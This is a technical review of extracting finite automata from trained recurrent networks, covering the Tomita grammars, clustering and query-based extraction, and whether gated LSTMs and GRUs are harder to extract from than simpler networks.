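# Extracting Automata from LSTMs and GRUs: Whether It Is Harder than from Simple Recurrent Networks, and Why

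## Finite automata, recurrent networks and how one is extracted from the other

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has only finitely many states, often a handful, and a small table of rules for moving between them. Automaton extraction means building an automaton that gives the same answers as a trained network. Researchers have tried it since around 1990, mainly because a person can read an automaton and prove things about it, while the weights that store what a network has learned mean little individually.

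The best-known recurrent networks, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), have learned gates that control how much of the old state carries over at each step. The early successes at extraction used networks without gates. Researchers disagree about whether gates make extraction harder. A 2018 comparison mostly failed to extract correct automata from LSTMs and GRUs for the hardest of its test languages, but not all later experiments have produced the same result.

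### Automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of an alphabet $\Sigma$ of input symbols, a finite set $Q$ of states, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. To classify a string, the automaton starts in $q_0$, follows one transition per symbol, and accepts if it ends in a state in $F$. The strings it accepts form its language. A language is regular if it is the language of some DFA.

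For example, a two-state automaton can recognize parity, the set of strings over {0, 1} with an even number of 1s. Its states are Even, which is both the start state and the accepting state, and Odd. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. On the string 1101, which has three 1s, the automaton passes through Even, Odd, Even, Even, Odd and rejects the string because it ends in Odd.

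Different automata can accept the same language. One could also recognise parity with four states that count the 1s modulo 4 and accept on remainders 0 and 2. This machine has more states than it needs, because remainders 0 and 2 lead to the same answer whatever string follows, and so do 1 and 3. A minimisation algorithm merges such equivalent states and drops any state that no string can reach. The result is the minimal DFA, which is unique for each regular language apart from the names of the states. Extraction routinely relies on this uniqueness, because two runs of a method may give machines of very different sizes, and minimising both shows whether they accept the same language.

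### The Tomita grammars

The standard test set for extraction is seven small regular languages over 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita chose in 1982. The last column below shows how many of the 2,047 strings of length 10 or less belong to each language, as counted by Watrous and Kuhn in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. The state counts are for the minimal DFA and include any "dead" state, from which no accepting state can be reached.

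| Grammar | Strings in the language | States | Members up to length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s (`1*`) | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 (`(10)*`) | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | 1,103 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 683 |
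| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty (`0*1*0*1*`) | 5 | 561 |

Grammars 5 and 6 are the hardest because changing a single symbol so often changes the correct answer. Their size is not the cause, since grammar 6 needs only three states. In a string of even length, flipping one symbol (a 0 to a 1 or the reverse) turns two even counts of 0s and 1s into two odd ones, or two odd counts into two even ones, so under grammar 5 the correct answer always changes. Strings of odd length are all outside that language. Under grammar 6, a flip shifts the difference between the counts by 2, which always takes an accepted string out of the language and brings a rejected string in if the flipped symbol is of the right kind. Under grammar 1, by contrast, the first 0 makes the string rejected, and the network can ignore everything that follows.

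Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this observation into two measures. If $r_p$ is the share of strings of length $N$ that belong to a grammar $G$, their entropy is

$$H(G) = 1 + \limsup_{N\to\infty} \frac{\log_2\big(r_p(1-r_p)\big)}{N}.$$

For grammar 1, which has one member at each length, $r_p = 2^{-N}$ and the entropy is 0. The entropy is also 0 for grammars 2 and 7, lies between 0 and 1 for grammars 3 and 4, and reaches 1 for grammars 5 and 6, whose members make up a steady share of all strings. The other measure is the average number of flips between a string and the nearest string with the opposite label. At length 14, the average is 4.00 for grammars 1 and 2, 1.75 for grammar 7, 1.30 and 1.22 for grammars 3 and 4, and 1.00 for grammars 5 and 6. The flip count separates the hard grammars better at practical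 lengths, because grammars 4 and 6 both have an entropy of 0.92 at length 14.

Both measures describe only the languages, not any network, but training results agree with them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested one kind of ungated network. It classified every short test string correctly after about 40 passes through the training data for grammars 3 and 4, but needed 800 passes for grammar 5.

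### Five recurrent networks

All five networks below compute a new hidden state $h_t$ from the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the current symbol $x_t$. The symbol is encoded as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that symbol's position and 0s elsewhere. Capital letters stand for learned weights, $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ for a similar function with range −1 to 1. $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. After the last symbol, either one chosen neuron or a small classifier on top of the hidden state determines whether the network accepts the string.

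The Elman network, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, is the plainest:

$$h_t = \phi(Ux_t + Wh_{t-1} + b),$$

where $\phi$ is $\sigma$ or $\tanh$. Because $x_t$ is one-hot, the symbol only picks out a column of $U$ and adds it. The same matrix $W$ acts on the old state whichever symbol arrives.

In a second-order network, input and state multiply each other. Neuron $i$ follows

$$h_{t,i} = \phi\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\,h_{t-1,j}\,x_{t,k}\Big).$$

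With one-hot input, only one value of $k$ contributes to the sum, so each symbol in effect has its own transition matrix, much as each symbol has its own column in a DFA's transition table. For example, a single neuron can track the parity of the number of 1s, with $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$ on a 0 and $h_t = \tanh(-3h_{t-1})$ on a 1. If its state starts at 1, it stays near 0.995 while the count is even and near −0.995 while it is odd, however long the string is.

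An Elman network with one neuron cannot compute parity. Its single recurrent weight either keeps the order of two hidden states on every symbol or reverses it on every symbol, but parity needs the order kept on 0 and reversed on 1. Two neurons are enough. One solution, with nearly step-shaped sigmoids, uses hidden states close to (0, 0) and (1, 1) for Even and close to (1, 0) for Odd, so the automaton's Even state corresponds to two separate regions of the network's hidden state space.

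The multiplicative-integration network, or MI-RNN, lies between these two designs:

$$h_t = \tanh(\alpha \odot Ux_t \odot Wh_{t-1} + \beta_1 \odot Wh_{t-1} + \beta_2 \odot Ux_t + b).$$

Its first term multiplies input and state, and the remaining terms add them as an Elman network does. There is still only one matrix $W$, but each symbol can rescale the rows of $W$, or reverse their signs, through $\alpha \odot Ux_t$.

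The GRU adds gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. Leaving out constant terms, its equations are

$$z_t = \sigma(U_zx_t + W_zh_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(U_rx_t + W_rh_{t-1}),$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(U_hx_t + W_h(h_{t-1}\odot r_t)\big),$$
$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot\tilde h_t + z_t\odot h_{t-1}.$$

The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes old and new: where it is near 1 the neuron keeps its old value, and where it is near 0 the neuron takes the candidate. (Some authors swap the roles of $z_t$ and $1-z_t$.)

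An LSTM has three gates and a second vector, the cell state $c_t$:

$$i_t = \sigma(U_ix_t + W_ih_{t-1}), \quad f_t = \sigma(U_fx_t + W_fh_{t-1}), \quad o_t = \sigma(U_ox_t + W_oh_{t-1}),$$
$$g_t = \tanh(U_gx_t + W_gh_{t-1}),$$
$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state. The hidden state stays between −1 and 1, but the cell state is unbounded because it can grow by almost 1 at every step when the forget and input gates are both near 1.

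The next hidden state of an LSTM depends on $c_{t-1}$ as well as on $h_{t-1}$, so the same hidden state and input can lead to different next hidden states. Partly for this reason, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) used Elman networks for extraction in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. They wrote that both LSTMs and GRUs break the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. This is true of the LSTM's hidden state taken alone, but not of the GRU's, because $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ completely determine $h_t$, as in an Elman network. If GRUs are hard to extract from, there must be another reason.

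### Extraction by clustering

Clustering extraction rests on the hypothesis that a network that has learned a regular language well keeps its hidden states in separate clumps, each standing for a state of some DFA. Mike Casey's 1996 proof, which Ginn and colleagues cite, supports this by showing that a network that robustly models a regular language must organise its state space to correspond with the automaton. The proof establishes that the regions exist, but not that they are compact, evenly sized or easy for an algorithm to find.

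Wang and colleagues used a typical procedure in 2017. They ran the trained network on a set of strings and recorded the hidden state after every symbol. They then grouped the recorded vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that places $K$ centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The clusters became the states of a draft automaton, and the cluster containing the network's initial hidden state became the start state.

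For each cluster and input symbol, the procedure counts how often the network moved to each cluster next and keeps only the most frequent target as the transition. A cluster is accepting if the network accepts at the hidden states inside it. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a single response neuron for this and counted any value above 0.5 as acceptance. Finally, the procedure minimises the automaton.

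The two-neuron Elman network for parity makes a good trial. On the string 1101 its hidden state starts near (0, 0) and goes to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). With $K = 3$, k-means finds the three places, which one may call A for (0, 0), B for (1, 0) and C for (1, 1). Counting gives these transitions:

- from A, a 0 leads to A and a 1 to B;
- from B, a 0 leads to B and a 1 to C;
- from C, a 0 leads to A and a 1 to B.

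A and C are both accepting and have the same successors on both symbols, so minimisation merges them, and the result is the two-state parity automaton.

Suppose somebody who knows that parity needs two states sets $K = 2$. B is equally far from A and from C, so k-means may well put A and B into one cluster, M. When the network reads a 1, it goes from A to B, which is inside M, but from B it goes to C, so M has two possible targets for the same symbol. On long random strings the network visits B twice as often as A, so the majority rule sends M to C on a 1, and a majority vote also marks M as rejecting. The finished automaton wrongly accepts the string 1 and wrongly rejects the empty string.

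The network was deterministic and computed parity without a mistake, so it did not cause this apparent nondeterminism. J. F. Kolen had argued in 1994 that extraction can make a fully deterministic system look nondeterministic, and Wang and colleagues traced one form of this to merged clusters. Their remedy was a larger $K$. Extra clusters do little harm, because they either duplicate a state, which minimisation removes, or collect a few stray vectors. With too few clusters, extraction fails. Wang and colleagues trained ten second-order networks per grammar and extracted an automaton from each with every $K$ from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the automata were correct. The lowest rate was 50%, for grammar 3. All the training strings had at least three symbols, and the networks learned that restriction along with the grammar. The automaton for grammar 3 therefore had six states instead of five,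 and every run with $K$ below six was bound to fail.

One can also repair a mixed cluster directly. Ginn and colleagues look for any cluster that has two targets for one symbol, each above a minimum count, and split it by fitting a classifier that separates the hidden states leading to one target from those leading to the other. Watrous and Kuhn used a cruder version of this idea in the early 1990s. They cut the range of each neuron into intervals and moved the cuts whenever two transitions conflicted. They concluded that if no set of cuts worked, the network might have no finite-state interpretation.

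### Extraction by queries

Unlike clustering, which requires access to the hidden states, query extraction in its simplest form needs only the network's outputs. It builds on work in learning theory that was unrelated to neural networks. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) presented L*, an algorithm that learns any regular language exactly from a teacher who can answer two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner gives the teacher a string and is told whether it is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a DFA, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

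L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix, a string that leads from the start state to some state. Each column belongs to a suffix, a string used as a test. The entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because at least one suffix gives different results for them. L* assumes that prefixes with equal rows lead to the same state until it finds evidence against this.

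For parity the table begins with the empty string, ε, as its only prefix and its only suffix. Membership queries show that ε is in the language, that 0 is too, and that 1 is not. The row for 1 matches no state found so far, so L* makes 1 a second state and asks about its extensions, 10 and 11. The table now reads:

| Prefix | Followed by ε | State |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | Even |
| 1 | reject | Odd |
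| 0 | accept | Even |
| 10 | reject | Odd |
| 11 | accept | Even |

The table is now closed, meaning that every extension of a known state has a row that matches a known state. L* can then build a hypothesis from the table, in which a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches between Even and Odd. This is the parity automaton, so the teacher confirms it after five membership queries and one equivalence query, with no counterexample needed because parity is so simple.

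Grammar 5 does need one. The language contains ε but not 0 or 1, so 0 and 1 have identical rows and L* treats them as one state. Since 00 is in the language and 01 is not, the resulting two-state hypothesis accepts 10 as well as 00. The teacher returns 10 as a counterexample. Appending 0 to the prefixes 0 and 1 gives 00, which is in the language, and 10, which is not, so L* adds the suffix 0 as a column to separate them. The new hypothesis has three states and wrongly accepts 011. From that counterexample L* gets the suffix 1, which separates 01 from 1. With three columns the table has four distinct rows, which give the correct automaton. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs at most $n-1$ counterexamples for a language whose minimal DFA has $n$ states.

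Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are then trivial to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries have no exact answer and require some kind of search.

### Two scores, and the first results

The accuracy of an extracted automaton is the share of test strings on which it agrees with the target language. Its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the network it came from. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms, and Weiss and colleagues report fidelity as accuracy. The two scores are equal when the network makes no errors, but they can differ when it does, as the early experiments show.

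Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the hidden space by a fixed grid rather than by clustering. Omlin and Giles, who describe the method in detail, cut the range of each of the $N$ neurons into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ boxes. Starting from the initial hidden state, they feed the network each symbol and note which box the next hidden state falls in. A new box becomes a new state of the automaton, and the first hidden state to enter it represents the whole box. They repeat this from each new state until no symbol leads to a new box. With eight neurons and $q = 2$ there are 256 boxes. With 50 neurons there would be about $10^{15}$, which is one reason later researchers turned to k-means.

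Different values of $q$ can give different automata. Omlin and Giles raised $q$ step by step from 2 and took the first automaton that classified the whole training set correctly, which in their experiments was also the smallest. They tested this on a random language whose minimal DFA has ten states, training 25 second-order networks of eight neurons for each size of training set. After training on 1,000 short strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000, while the automata chosen this way misclassified 0.02%. Automata from larger values of $q$ that also fitted the training data misclassified 4.41%, only slightly less than the networks.

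So the extracted automaton was more accurate than the network, and to that extent unfaithful to it. This is because an automaton is always exactly in Even or Odd, while a network's hidden state can drift a little with each symbol, and over a thousand symbols the drift may carry it into the wrong region. In a companion paper, *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) attributed the network's decline in accuracy on long strings to this instability, and gave a way to set the weights of a second-order network by hand so that it implements a given DFA.

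In an earlier experiment, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton, which they did not look at, and trained four second-order networks on 1,000 of its strings. Three of the networks learned the training set. Most values of $q$ gave large automata, usually with more than 100 states, and no two of these were alike. But one ten-state automaton turned up repeatedly, from networks of different sizes, and when the group checked, it matched the hidden one. The networks still made errors on up to about 1% of strings of length 15 or less.

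Nearly all of this work used second-order networks. Giles and colleagues reported in one sentence, as a preliminary result without figures, that extraction from first-order (Elman) networks gave the same automata, but that these networks took longer to train and more often failed to learn at all. If that held generally, second-order networks would be easier to train, but a successfully trained Elman network would be no harder to extract from. This work came before the gated designs, the LSTM in 1997 and the GRU in 2014.

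## The 2018 comparison that found LSTMs and GRUs hard to extract from

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) were, to their knowledge, the first to study how the choice of recurrent network affects extraction. Their paper, *A Comparison of Rule Extraction for Different Recurrent Neural Network Models*, is titled *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* in its final version. Ginn and colleagues cited it in 2026 as evidence that gated networks are far harder to extract from. The results are less simple than that, because the Elman network, which has no gates, did at least as badly as the gated networks.

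### Design

Wang and colleagues compared seven networks: an MI-RNN, a GRU, an LSTM, and sigmoid and tanh versions of both an Elman network and a second-order network. They left out ReLU, a common activation function with no upper limit, because unbounded hidden states are hard to cluster.

The training data were random strings of 0s and 1s, labelled according to the grammar. For grammar 5, the strings had 4 to 12 symbols, and 36.7% of them went into the training set. If the data included all 8,176 strings of those lengths, the training set had about 3,000. Grammars 1, 2 and 7 accept very few strings, so the group repeated the accepted ones to give the networks enough examples.

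One neuron in the hidden layer gave the network's answer, with a target of 1 for accepted strings and 0 for rejected ones. The networks had no separate output layer, so anything they learned about the grammar had to be in their recurrent part. The group trained each network until its loss converged and its errors on the test strings approached zero.

As in their 2017 study, they trained each network ten times, from different random initial hidden states, and ran k-means with every $K$ from 3 to 15. This gave 130 automata for each pair of network and grammar, or 6,370 in total. They reported the automata's average accuracy on the test strings and their success rate, the share of automata that made no mistakes.

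To keep the comparison fair, the group gave all networks about the same number of weights and biases, and therefore different numbers of neurons. For grammar 5 the number was 30,100. A second-order network with $n$ neurons and three input symbols (0, 1 and a marker for the end of the string) has $3n^2$ weights and $n$ biases, which is exactly 30,100 for $n = 100$. The equations of the other networks give their approximate sizes:

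| Network | Parameters with $n$ neurons | $n$ for about 30,100 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | $3n^2 + n$ | 100 |
| Elman | $n^2 + 4n$ | 171 |
| MI-RNN | $n^2 + 7n$ | 170 |
| GRU | $3n^2 + 9n$ | 99 |
| LSTM | $4n^2 + 12n$ | 85 |

The GRU and the second-order network thus had almost the same number of neurons, so k-means clustered vectors of almost the same length. A shortage of neurons is also unlikely to explain any of the failures. In 2017, Wang and colleagues found that second-order networks with more than 20 neurons gave the correct automaton for grammar 3 with most values of $K$, and all five networks in the 2018 comparison had several times that many neurons.

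### Three classes of grammar

The group used the entropy and the average flip count to sort the grammars by difficulty. The entropy is based on placing all $2^N$ strings of length $N$ around a ring in random order and counting how often two neighbours have different labels. If the grammar accepts a share $r_p$ of the strings, the expected count is $2r_p(1-r_p)2^N$. The entropy is the base-2 logarithm of this expected count, divided by $N$, in the limit of long strings. At length 8, grammar 5 accepts half of the 256 strings, so the expected count is 128 and the value is 7/8. Grammar 1 accepts only one string of that length, so the expected count is about 2 and the value is about 1/8.

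Wang and colleagues proved that every regular language over two symbols falls into one of three classes, depending on how the number of accepted strings (or of rejected strings, if these are fewer) grows with $N$:

- In the polynomial class (grammars 1, 2 and 7), the number grows like a polynomial in $N$ and the entropy is 0. For these three grammars the flip count rises without limit. Grammar 7, for example, accepts $\binom{N-1}{3} + 2\binom{N-1}{2} + 2(N-1) + 2$ strings of length $N$.
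- In the exponential class (grammars 3 and 4), the number grows like $b^N$ with $b$ below 2, and the entropy is $\log_2 b$. For grammar 4, the number at each length is the sum of the numbers at the three lengths before it, so $b$ is about 1.84 and the entropy about 0.88.
- In the proportional class (grammars 5 and 6), the number is a fixed share of $2^N$ and the entropy is 1. Grammar 6 accepts about a third of all strings. Grammar 5 accepts half of those with even length and none of the others.

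Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* that the minimal automata differ too. Those for grammars 1 to 4 and 7 each have one absorbing state, which the automaton never leaves once it enters. In grammar 4 this is the dead state reached after 000. The automata for grammars 5 and 6 have no absorbing state, so the answer isn't fixed until the last symbol.

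Neither measure captures difficulty exactly. For example, the language of all strings that begin with 1 contains half of all strings, and changing the first symbol always changes the answer. Its entropy and flip count are therefore both 1, which puts it in the same class as grammars 5 and 6, but a network can recognise it by storing only the first symbol. Grammars 5 and 6 are harder because each symbol always changes the automaton's state and never takes two different states to the same one, so later symbols never cancel the effect of an early mistake.

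The classes also describe behavior as strings become very long, but the longest strings in the experiment had 16 symbols. At length 8, grammar 7 has slightly higher entropy (0.86) than grammar 6 (0.85).

### Results

On grammars 1, 2 and 7, all the networks gave good automata once $K$ was large enough, which for grammar 2 meant above 6. The Elman networks gave far fewer perfect automata for grammar 2 than the other networks, although their average accuracy was also close to 100%. For grammar 7, every network produced at least 20 automata with an accuracy of 10% or less. The minimal DFA for this grammar has five states, so the twenty runs with $K = 3$ or $K = 4$ could not find it.

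On grammars 3 and 4, the accuracy of the automata rose towards 100% for every network as $K$ increased. Second-order networks reached that level with a smaller $K$ than the others.

Grammars 5 and 6 separated the networks sharply:

| Network | Gates | Grammar 5 | Grammar 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | no | high success rate | high success rate |
| MI-RNN | no | success rate just above zero | high success rate |
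| Elman | no | no correct automaton | no correct automaton |
| GRU | yes | no correct automaton | no correct automaton |
| LSTM | yes | no correct automaton | no correct automaton |

The second-order network with sigmoid activation had even higher success rates on these two grammars than on the easier ones. This is probably in part because the automata for these grammars have only four and three states, so few values of $K$ were too small. Raising $K$ to 15, the highest value the group tried, did not improve the accuracy for the Elman networks, GRUs or LSTMs.

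When discussing success rates, Wang and colleagues count the MI-RNN among the networks that gave correct automata for both hard grammars, one of which is grammar 5. When discussing accuracy, they credit only second-order networks with doing well on grammar 5. Both statements can be true, since a few perfect automata out of 130 hardly change the average accuracy.

The group also ran significance tests comparing the sigmoid second-order network with each of the other types. Its average accuracy was significantly higher in every case except against the GRU and LSTM on grammar 7, where the p-values were 0.81 and 0.82. On grammar 3, its lead in success rate over the Elman network, the MI-RNN and the GRU was not significant.

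For the success rates on grammar 5, the p-value was $5.49 \times 10^{-14}$ against each of the Elman network, the GRU and the LSTM. On grammar 6, it was $1.72 \times 10^{-7}$ against all three. We would expect identical values if none of the three ever produced a correct automaton.

### Which networks the gap separates

The comparison therefore found a gap between second-order networks and the rest, with the MI-RNN in between, but no gap between gated networks and Elman networks. On the hard grammars, the Elman network failed as completely as the LSTM and the GRU, and its tanh version had the worst success rates on most grammars.

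Wang and colleagues were surprised that LSTMs and GRUs failed, given how well these networks do on other tasks, and suggested that the gates may hide information that extraction needs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Elman network has no gates.

The results give no reason to expect that replacing an LSTM with an Elman network will make extraction easier, but they don't show that gates are harmless either. When three networks all score zero, the test can't rank them, and a somewhat easier test might have found a difference in either direction. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) repeated the comparison with LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and MI-RNNs but without an Elman network, so it can't show whether gates matter.

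### The follow-up on verification

Later in 2018, four of the six authors used extraction to check whether small changes to a string can fool a network. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeated the results of the comparison and drew the same conclusions. Only second-order networks and MI-RNNs gave correct automata for grammars 5 and 6, and Elman networks did worst on most grammars. The success rates they printed for second-order networks come from their 2017 study, not the comparison.

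They added a test of fidelity. Since fidelity is always 1 when neither the network nor its automaton makes a mistake, the group flipped the labels of four training strings, trained the networks on this slightly wrong data and extracted automata with $K = 20$. The fidelity of these automata was:

| Network | Grammar 3 | Grammar 4 | Grammar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
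| Elman | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| MI-RNN | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GRU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The automata from GRUs were about as faithful as those from second-order networks. Extraction clearly failed only for the MI-RNN, which had come second in the original comparison. Wang and colleagues attributed this to a greater sensitivity to wrong labels, and found that its automata became more faithful as $K$ rose from 6 to 30. But the figures come from a single trial, and the group reported none for grammars 5 and 6, where the networks had differed most.

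The robustness test used strings of 200 symbols that the network classified correctly. The group looked for single edits that changed the network's answer but not the correct one. No edit did this to second-order networks or MI-RNNs, so they got the maximum score of 1. The lowest score was 0.99 for a GRU and 0.96 for an LSTM. The Elman network scored 0.04 on accepted strings of grammar 3.

This test measures the networks rather than the extraction. The Elman network had learned grammar 3 almost perfectly on strings of up to 14 symbols, but at 200 symbols, a single edit that should not have changed its classification nearly always did. Success on short strings therefore does not prove that a network works like the target automaton, and if it doesn't, there may be no correct automaton to extract.

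### Whether the networks had learned the hard grammars

The same doubt applies to LSTMs and GRUs on grammars 5 and 6. In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues tested only learning, not extraction. They trained each network on strings of up to 22 symbols, for at most 100 passes through the data, and tested it on strings of up to 28. On grammar 6, only the second-order network and two closely related networks did consistently well, and they did so even with five to seven neurons. GRUs and LSTMs with 100 neurons had difficulty learning this grammar.

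The results split almost the same way as the extraction results, though this experiment involved no clustering. Part of what looked like a failure of extraction in 2018 may therefore have been a failure of learning. But the networks in the 2018 comparison had trained until they made almost no errors. Also, 100 passes is a short training run; in 2017 the group's second-order network had needed 800 for grammar 5.

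Small gaps in learning may also matter more on the hard grammars. On grammar 3, Wang and colleagues could extract the correct automaton after 10 passes, while the network still made mistakes. On grammar 5, the extracted automaton stayed at 67% accuracy and became correct only when the network stopped making mistakes.

Zhang, Wang and Giles, who had all worked on the 2018 comparison, used a much longer limit of 5,000 passes in *An Entropy Metric for Regular Grammar Classification and Learning* (2021). They trained Elman networks, second-order networks, GRUs and LSTMs ten times each on grammars 1, 3 and 5. All four types learned grammar 5 much more slowly and less consistently than grammars 1 and 3. LSTMs that had not fully learned grammar 3 tended to miss 101 at the end of a string, while Elman networks that had not fully learned it tended to miscount repeated symbols.

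In the 2018 comparison, the choice of network mattered a great deal for extraction on grammars 5 and 6. Second-order networks gave correct automata at a high rate, while Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs gave none. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the choice of grammar seems to matter more than the network, which may hold for the speed of learning, the quantity they measured.

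## The view that architecture decides how cleanly states separate

One explanation of the 2018 results is that a network's update rule determines how its hidden states are arranged. On this view, second-order networks keep an automaton's states in separate clusters because their equations resemble a transition table. Gated networks do not, because their more complicated equations let them distinguish states without keeping them far apart. Wang and colleagues suggested both ideas in discussing their comparison.

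### States that k-means cannot separate

All the networks in the comparison classified their training strings perfectly, and the LSTMs and GRUs learned to do so fastest. Extraction still failed on the hardest grammars, and Wang and colleagues proposed that this was because the hidden states of a gated network "may not be spatially separable". K-means would then put different automaton states into one cluster, although the gates could still distinguish them by acting as decoders.

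In a GRU or an Elman network that makes no mistakes, two different states of the minimal DFA never share a hidden state. If two strings led to the same hidden state, the network would give the same answers after every continuation, so the strings would belong to the same DFA state. But the hidden states for different DFA states could still lie very close together, or in regions with curved boundaries, and k-means produces only flat boundaries.

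An LSTM is less constrained, because part of its memory is in the cell state. Since $h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$, an output gate near 0 makes all hidden states nearly 0, however different the cell states are. A one-neuron LSTM for parity shows how this could make clustering fail. When it reads a 0, its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0, so the cell state stays the same. When it reads a 1, its forget gate is 0 and its input gate is 1, so the cell state becomes $\tanh(-3h_{t-1})$. If the output gate is 1 and the cell state starts at 0.978, each 1 switches the cell state between 0.978 and −0.978, and the hidden state between 0.752 and −0.752.

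If the output gate is set to 0.01 and the weight is changed from −3 to −300, the cell state behaves exactly as before, but the hidden states for Even and Odd are only 0.015 apart. The large weight magnifies this difference whenever the network uses it, and an end-of-string marker could open the output gate and restore the answer to full size.

K-means would still find the two groups if this were the only neuron, because it depends only on relative distances. But suppose a second neuron takes values spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 that are unrelated to parity. K-means minimises the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres, and until $K$ is above roughly 65, cutting the second neuron's range into short intervals reduces that total more than separating Even from Odd does. Wang and colleagues stopped at $K = 15$, and their LSTMs for grammar 5 had about 85 neurons.

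This argument applies to the 2018 comparison. Wang and colleagues clustered each network's hidden vectors, which for the LSTM meant $h_t$, and they don't mention including the cell state. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) instead joined the LSTM's hidden state and cell state into one vector before clustering. In the example above, that would put Even and Odd almost 2 apart.

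However, an LSTM can hide its states only up to a point. Its gates and its candidate depend on $h_{t-1}$, not on $c_{t-1}$, so closing the output gate also keeps the cell's information from reaching them. Suppose the output gate stayed completely closed until the end of the string. Each symbol would then multiply the cell state by a fixed positive number, the forget gate, and add a constant. For parity, the first 1 must move the cell of the answering neuron from an accepting value to a rejecting one, say downwards. A second 1 would then move it further down, so the LSTM would wrongly reject 11. By the same argument, this LSTM could not recognize grammar 5, which accepts 00 but not 0, or grammar 6, which accepts 000 but not 0.

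On grammars 5 and 6, therefore, the hidden state must at least weakly reflect the automaton state. For grammar 1, an LSTM only has to remember whether a 0 has occurred, and it could keep that information entirely out of its hidden state. Extraction still worked well on grammar 1, even though it offers the greatest opportunity for this. That does not refute the explanation, because training may never produce an LSTM that stores the information this way.

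The LSTM's cell state cannot explain the GRU's failure, because a GRU has no separate cell state. Its reset gate keeps old values out of the candidate state, but those values are still in the hidden state that k-means receives. A GRU could store an automaton state as a small difference between hidden states and magnify it with large weights, but an Elman network could do the same without gates.

### Multiplication and transition tables

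The other idea, that multiplying input and state suits automata, starts from the fact that one can write a DFA as a set of matrices. Each state becomes a vector with a single 1, and each symbol becomes a matrix that turns the vector of the current state into the vector of the next. For parity, let (1, 0) stand for Even and (0, 1) for Odd. The matrices for the two symbols are

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

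The first matrix leaves the state unchanged and the second swaps Even and Odd. A second-order network also has one matrix per symbol, followed by a nonlinearity, and Wang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that its quadratic form "directly represents" the transitions. This network needs only one hidden state for each of the two automaton states, and k-means with $K=2$ recovers the automaton.

The nonlinearity raises a difficulty, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1 and small errors might build up. Omlin and Giles solved this in 1996 with a network of $n+1$ neurons for a DFA with $n$ states: one neuron for each state and one for the answer. The weights depend on a single positive number $H$:

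- If symbol $k$ leads from state $j$ to state $i$, then $W_{ijk}=H$.
- If symbol $k$ leads out of state $j$, then neuron $j$ also inhibits itself, with $W_{jjk}=-H$.
- The weight from neuron $j$ to the answer neuron is $H$ if the next state is accepting and $-H$ if it is rejecting.
- Every state neuron has a bias of $-H/2$, and all other weights between state neurons are 0.

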